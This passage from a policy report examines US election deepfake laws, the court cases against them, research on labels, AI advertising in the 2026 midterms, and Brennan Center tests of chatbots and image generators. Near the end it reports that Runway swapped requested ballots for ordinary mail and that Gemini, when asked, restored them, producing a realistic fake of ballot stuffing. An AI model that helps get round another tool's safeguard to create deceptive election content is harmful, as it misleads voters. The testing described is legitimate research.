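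Even a broad right to sue may not produce a quick remedy. Goldberg notes that a candidate usually has to request an injunction before the two sides have exchanged evidence. The candidate can wait for better evidence while the deepfake spreads, or go to court at once and risk losing.

### The Biden robocall

The fake Biden robocalls told thousands of New Hampshire voters, days before the January 2024 primary, to save their vote for November. Voting in a primary doesn't prevent anyone from voting in the general election, so the message misled them about how voting works as well as about who was speaking.

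New Hampshire had no law on election deepfakes at the time. Prosecutors used older laws to charge Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, who had no formal ties to a campaign. Larkin counted 26 charges, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, fined Kramer $6 million under its rules against falsifying caller ID.

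A jury acquitted Kramer of all the state charges in June 2025. According to *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026), the defence argued that the laws did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary and Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so nobody can be sure this argument persuaded them. But the argument had nothing to do with AI, and a deepfake law that protected only declared candidates could have had the same weakness.

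New Hampshire enacted two deepfake bills in the summer of 2024, according to Public Citizen, and one was a disclosure law. Someone trying to trick voters into staying home is unlikely to disclose that a voice is fake, so such a law would mainly have given prosecutors another charge.

Panditharatne and colleagues use the robocall as their leading example of why new rules against voter suppression are needed. But the 60-day ban they propose might not cover it, because the recording didn't depict broken equipment, a blocked polling place or an obstructive election worker. Their broader proposal against lies about how to vote would fit better if a court accepted that "save your vote" was a false statement about the voting rules.

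The Center also wants tighter rules on political robocalls. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that its restrictions on artificial voices apply to AI, but federal law does little to restrict political robocalls to landlines. Older people are more likely to have landlines and are particularly vulnerable to deceptive schemes. The Center would close that loophole and require callers to mobile phones to get consent specifically for AI-generated content. Louisiana has since taken a different approach. According to the Kansas Press Association, it requires an AI warning on certain campaign calls that use an artificial version of a public figure's voice.

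### Should the law mention the technology at all?

Powers Gardner and Cleland think legislators should punish deception and stop trying to define AI. A narrow definition lets a bad actor tell the same lie with a different tool, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing or even autocomplete. As a general principle, they think using AI should neither make lawful conduct unlawful nor excuse unlawful conduct.

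Powers Gardner and Cleland would have laws target specific harms, such as lies about voting procedures, impersonation of candidates or officials, fabricated endorsements and hidden funding. The laws would cover only speakers who know a statement is false and intend to deceive voters or keep them from voting. They would apply shortly before an election, focus on campaigns and paid consultants, and protect parody and news reporting. Powers Gardner and Cleland prefer disclosure to a ban where disclosure would be enough.

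Much of this matches the Center's position. Panditharatne and colleagues also reject definitions that cover only AI. Their test of what a reasonable viewer would believe addresses much of the worry about photo editing, because brightening a picture doesn't change what people think happened in it.

The remaining disagreement is over whether digital manipulation should trigger legal duties. For the Center it should, while Powers Gardner and Cleland want the same transparency rules for an advertisement whether a person or an algorithm produced it. The difference shows in how each approach would probably treat particular cases:

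| Case | The Center's proposals | Laws aimed only at conduct |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign uses a cloned voice to make its opponent seem to confess to a crime | Lawful with a label | Unlawful impersonation if meant to deceive, unless disclosure is enough |
| A campaign hires an actor to imitate the opponent's voice for the same purpose | No deepfake label if nobody altered the recording | Same as for the cloned voice |
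| A consultant's robocall gives voters the wrong election date | Unlawful with any kind of voice | Unlawful with any kind of voice |
| A campaign's chatbot gives voters accurate information | Needs a label | No special label |
| Someone alters footage of ballot counting to suggest fraud after the polls close | Unlawful only if legislators adopt the optional ban on false doubt about elections | Not clearly covered |

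The conduct approach is more consistent about the hired actor. The Center's approach is stronger on chatbots, because a program that can talk to every voter at once has no close human equivalent. Neither deals convincingly with the altered footage, although Powers Gardner and Cleland say election officials now worry more about such fake evidence than about fake candidate advertisements. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that people had used AI to manipulate ballot-counting footage during California's June 2026 primary.

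Existing laws against deception also have gaps, as the Kramer verdict suggests. Powers Gardner and Cleland acknowledge that state coverage is uneven and that many political lies remain legal. They would close those gaps with rules about conduct, while the Center would rely partly on rules about synthetic media.

The R Street Institute's objection is more basic, because it opposes labelling requirements as well as bans. Its *AI and the 2024 Election Series Part IV* calls both approaches cautionary tales. Its 2025 review of state bills argued that enforcement makes courts and regulators decide what is true in politics. The review pointed to a Montana bill that would let candidates seek injunctions, let a state commissioner impose fines and allow up to two years in prison after repeated violations.

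This concern is weaker when the dispute is over whether a candidate said certain words, because a court can often establish that from evidence. It is stronger when an edited clip puts real words in a misleading order, because the Center's test then requires a judge to decide how much the editing changed their meaning.

R Street also worries that people who get used to labels will assume that anything without one is genuine. The Center's limits could make this worse because they leave unpaid posts and minor alterations unlabelled, but labelling everything would make the warnings useless. Panditharatne and colleagues don't resolve that conflict. R Street is less critical of rules confined to voting procedures. It said that a Massachusetts bill would have been meaningfully limited if it had covered only the voting process, not false endorsements, though it doubted that the bill as written would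 survive in court.

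## How have these approaches fared in court and in elections?

A federal judge in California struck down both broad deepfake laws he reviewed. Minnesota's ban is still in force, but no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. None of these cases tested a requirement for a plain label on paid campaign advertisements, the Brennan Center's main recommendation.

### The Harris video and AB 2839

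In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who publishes political parodies as "Mr. Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice belittled her candidacy. Governor Gavin Newsom replied that such videos should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued the same day, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (Pollard, 2025), an entry in a database of civil rights cases. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, later joined the litigation, as did X and the video platform Rumble. Kohls did not challenge AB 2355, which requires campaigns to label their AI-generated advertisements.

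Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked California's AB 2839 provisionally on 2 October 2024 and permanently on 29 August 2025. In the second opinion, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that the law restricted far more speech than that interest required. The state's evidence included the fake Biden robocalls.

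Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished a fake that might hurt a candidate but not one that made a candidate look good. He also found that it discriminated by speaker, because it let candidates and broadcasters use labels where most other people faced a ban.

California compared AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez thought the comparison failed. Fraud requires that someone rely on the lie and be harmed by it, and defamation law lets only the injured person sue. AB 2839 required only that the content be "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and it let anyone who received the content sue, even over a repost.

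He also found the law too vague. A satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders might please some voters and repel others, so its maker couldn't know whether it would harm the candidate. California had argued earlier in the case that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real, but at the hearing its lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the video.

Mendez said California could instead have limited the law to false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting, or to lies that actually interfere with voters. It could also have allowed only candidates who had suffered harm to sue, or paid for public education about AI. He also pointed to fact-checking. The state's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract them, but the challengers' expert described Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, and X's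 chatbot Grok as solutions already in use.

This part of the opinion has the weakest evidence. People can adopt a tool that doesn't work well, and Grok had given voters false information about ballot deadlines in 2024. But under strict scrutiny, the test courts apply to laws like this one, California had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and it had not.

The ruling on labels matters more for other states. AB 2839 allowed satire that carried a disclaimer, and California asked Mendez to apply the more lenient standard that courts use for campaign finance disclosure. He refused, holding that a law that makes people add a message to political speech must pass strict scrutiny, and that satire has little in common with campaign finance anyway. He wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and the required type was so large that the label would have filled the screen in many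 videos.

The injunction protects only the plaintiffs named in the case from California's enforcement of AB 2839. Anyone else would have had to bring their own challenge, though citing the court's opinion would have helped them a great deal.

### AB 2655 and Section 230

AB 2655 required large platforms to remove some deceptive election content and label other such content. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that the challengers argued the law would chill political speech and violate Section 230 by treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post.

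At a hearing on 5 August 2025, Mendez decided the case on the second argument alone, ruling that Section 230 overrides the state law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) gives the same ground. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* dates a written order to 20 August. California agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service that Section 230 protects, so Mendez did not need to decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment.

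Legislators can try to repair a law like AB 2839 by narrowing it. But narrowing AB 2655 would not help if the law still held platforms responsible for their users' posts, because only Congress can change Section 230. The ruling on AB 2655 therefore casts doubt on the Center's proposal that states require platforms to find and label deceptive election content.

California appealed on 19 September 2025, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. X defended its victory in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, does not appear to have ruled by August 2026. It may have less to decide about the older wording of AB 2839, because California rewrote the law's provisions through AB 502 in October 2025.

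### Two challenges to Minnesota's ban

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. They asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the state from enforcing the law during the case. A district judge refused, and the Eighth Circuit, the region's appeals court, upheld the refusal on 9 February 2026.

Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson was denied an injunction because she had waited 16 months after the law passed to request it, which undercut her claim that she needed urgent help. According to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026), the appeals court held only that the district judge had not abused her discretion. A court could still strike down the law when it considers the First Amendment claims themselves.

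X brought its own suit against Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, raising constitutional and Section 230 claims. internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reports that the court paused the constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended and let the Section 230 claim go ahead.

X lost that round on 3 December 2025. According to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*, Judge Laura Provinzino found that X had no standing, or right to bring the claim, because it had not shown that the law could harm it. FindLaw explains that X had pointed to no injury so far and was unlikely to spread deepfakes recklessly or try to influence an election with them.

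Minnesota's law also covers anyone who agrees to disseminate a deepfake, so X's contract with its users could have mattered. According to a passage quoted in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, a review of internet cases by law professor Goldman (2025), X had not shown that it enters into its terms of service to disseminate deepfakes. The passage adds that those terms make clear that X does not endorse what its users intend.

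X won in California because that state's law put duties directly on platforms, and lost in Minnesota because Provinzino read that state's law as aimed at the people who post. The two judges did not disagree about Section 230. The Kohls appeal, which was the reason for delaying X's constitutional claims, is now over.

### How well the Center's prediction has held up

The Center expected broad bans to fail and disclosure laws to do better. Its prediction about bans was partly hindsight, since the report came out in February 2025, four months after Mendez first blocked AB 2839, but it has held up in California. Mendez's suggestion of a law limited to lies about voting procedures is very close to the Center's targeted prohibition, though he was not ruling on such a law and did not promise to uphold one.

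The record on labels is less encouraging. Mendez's first order found that AB 2839's disclaimers probably compelled speech unlawfully. The R Street Institute left out that order when it described disclosure, early in 2025, as a policy that no federal court had blocked. A court has also permanently enjoined Hawaii's disclosure law.

Mendez's reasoning also weakens the Center's main legal argument. Panditharatne and colleagues defend labels by analogy with campaign finance disclosure, and Mendez rejected that analogy, at least for satirists. Another court could easily accept it for campaigns that buy advertising, since they already have to say who paid.

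The judge also refused to strike down only part of AB 2839. The remaining label rules would have covered only humour and candidates' deepfakes of themselves, not deceptive media in general. By that reasoning, a state that requires labels only on paid political speech, as the Center advises, would have to explain why it exempts other speech.

AB 502 answers some of Mendez's objections, and the Center's proposals answer some too:

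| Mendez's objection to AB 2839 | AB 502 | The Center's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who receives the content can sue | The person depicted can sue; people who only see it cannot | Affected voters can sue over deepfakes meant to stop people voting |
| Satire needs a label | No label if a reasonable person would recognise the satire | A possible exemption for some satire |
| The label can fill the screen | Type of at least 4 per cent of the display's height or width, whichever is less | A short, plain label |
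| Harm to confidence in an election's outcome is too vague a test | Still covers content material to confidence in the "process or outcome" | An optional ban on content that casts false doubt on an election |

Both remain most vulnerable to legal challenge on the point in the last row, because a judge can much more easily check whether a polling place closed early than whether a video would shake the public's confidence.

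### What labels do to viewers

According to the Kansas Press Association, a 2025 study tested warning labels on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. People who saw the labels were less likely to believe the claims in the posts. But labels that said only that AI had made the image had little effect on people's willingness to share or otherwise engage with it.

That result is good enough for voters who see the labelled version, but less reassuring about people who receive a copy with the label cropped out. The experiments also measured what people said they would do with social media posts, so the findings may not apply to a campaign video on television.

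Labels can also make people doubt accurate information. In another study covered by the Kansas Press Association, people rated headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI. This supports the Center's view that states shouldn't require labels on harmless uses of AI, because a campaign that used AI to draw a background would lose credibility with no benefit to the public.

Earlier evidence suggests that AI labels can hurt the campaign that uses them. In 2024 the New York University Center on Technology Policy showed people advertisements for fictional candidates, some with labels based on the wording of state laws. The labels made viewers think less of the candidate who ran the advertisement. That is arguably the right result for an attack built on a deepfake, but it also gives campaigns a reason to leave the label off if they don't expect anyone to enforce the law.

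### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. By early September the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified at least 164 advertisements that campaigns and other groups had created or enhanced with AI, and nearly $80 million had been spent on them. By 11 October Wesleyan had counted 220 videos (*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Fortune, October 2026). More than 70 per cent did not disclose the use of AI, about the same share as in September.

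*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) cites a final count by Poynter, a journalism institute. About 90 per cent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. The $187 million total was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that the earlier figure was about $60,000. Better detection probably explains some of the increase, but not all of it, because the increase is so large.

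Wesleyan counted all uses of AI, including substitutes for stock footage, while most state laws cover only deceptive depictions, so its 70 per cent figure is not a rate of lawbreaking. Nineteen states had no election deepfake law in June 2026. Louisiana's new rule for campaign advertisements does not apply to federal candidates, who were on the ballot everywhere. In states with a 90-day window, the rules for the general election did not apply until 5 August.

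One of the deepfakes that Fortune described was a fabricated monologue by a candidate for the Senate in Texas. The state bans some deepfakes but doesn't require labels, so a missing label would not prove an offence.

Even where a law requires the label, leaving it off may not be enough for a conviction. In Louisiana, a violator can face a fine of up to $2,000 and two years in prison, but only after a finding that the advertisement damaged a candidate's reputation or deceived voters. Local district attorneys generally decide whether to prosecute. The state's board of ethics handles unlabelled AI phone calls separately, and can fine a first offender up to $2,500 and a repeat offender up to $5,000.

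It isn't clear that any state has yet punished someone under one of these laws for a deepfake in the midterms. The lawsuits in California and Minnesota offer little evidence about enforcement, because the challengers sued to stop the states from using the laws against them in future. New Hampshire's failed prosecution over the Biden robocalls relied on older statutes.

Maryland has a remedy that doesn't depend on a conviction. When its top election administrator receives credible reports of false information about voting procedures, results or rights, the administrator must publicly correct it. The Center recommends that attorneys general do much the same when election officials fail to. The administrator can also ask a court to order the removal of false information, but not from online services that merely host other people's posts. That exception avoids the conflict with Section 230 that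 defeated AB 2655, but the order may then have to go to an anonymous poster whom nobody can find.

### Digital labels and the Center's chatbot tests

The California AI Transparency Act avoids part of this difficulty because the label goes into the file when the AI system makes it. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the state's plan in three steps: mark AI-generated content as fake, mark much genuine content as real, and display those marks prominently online. The first step relies on "latent disclosures", such as watermarks. The act was written for AI providers with a significant user base, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

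The Brennan Center had started testing chatbots in February, before the act took effect, and Ahmed describes a study that ran until August. The researchers first gave six chatbots false claims about elections, based on the profiles and social media feeds of people who deny election results. All six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, but they made some factual mistakes. Claude, for example, wrongly said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

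The researchers then asked AI tools to make deceptive images, audio and video, and every tool produced something convincing. The fakes included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether this material was authentic, most got it wrong. Ahmed reported in October that chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images when the Center repeated the test after the act took effect.

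NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published a similar test in *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026). In January 2026, three leading chatbots failed to recognise videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in 78 to 95 per cent of prompts. They did much better when Sora's visible watermark was still there, but people can easily remove it.

A chatbot that fails these tests is not necessarily breaking California's law. As Ahmed describes it, the act requires companies to attach information about a file's origin and to offer the public a free detection tool. These requirements do not oblige a chatbot to check every picture a user uploads. The official tools also need work, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, which examined thirteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A voter who wants to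 check a suspicious image would also have to know that these tools exist and guess which company's to try.

In October, the Center's researchers repeated their requests for fake images. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. ChatGPT had improved, answering requests about election fraud with cartoons instead of the realistic fakes it had sometimes produced before.

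Some safeguards were easy to undo. Runway, a video and image generator, replaced the ballots in one requested scene with ordinary mail. The researchers uploaded the result to Gemini, which put the ballots back when asked. A law that regulates each company separately will have trouble with a fake made with two companies' products, unless the watermark from the first survives editing by the second.

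California has already changed the act through SB 1000, which was enacted on 30 September with immediate effect, less than five weeks before the midterms. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the act now extends to smaller companies whose AI systems are publicly accessible in California. SB 1000 also rewrote the rules on detection tools and on information about a file's origin.
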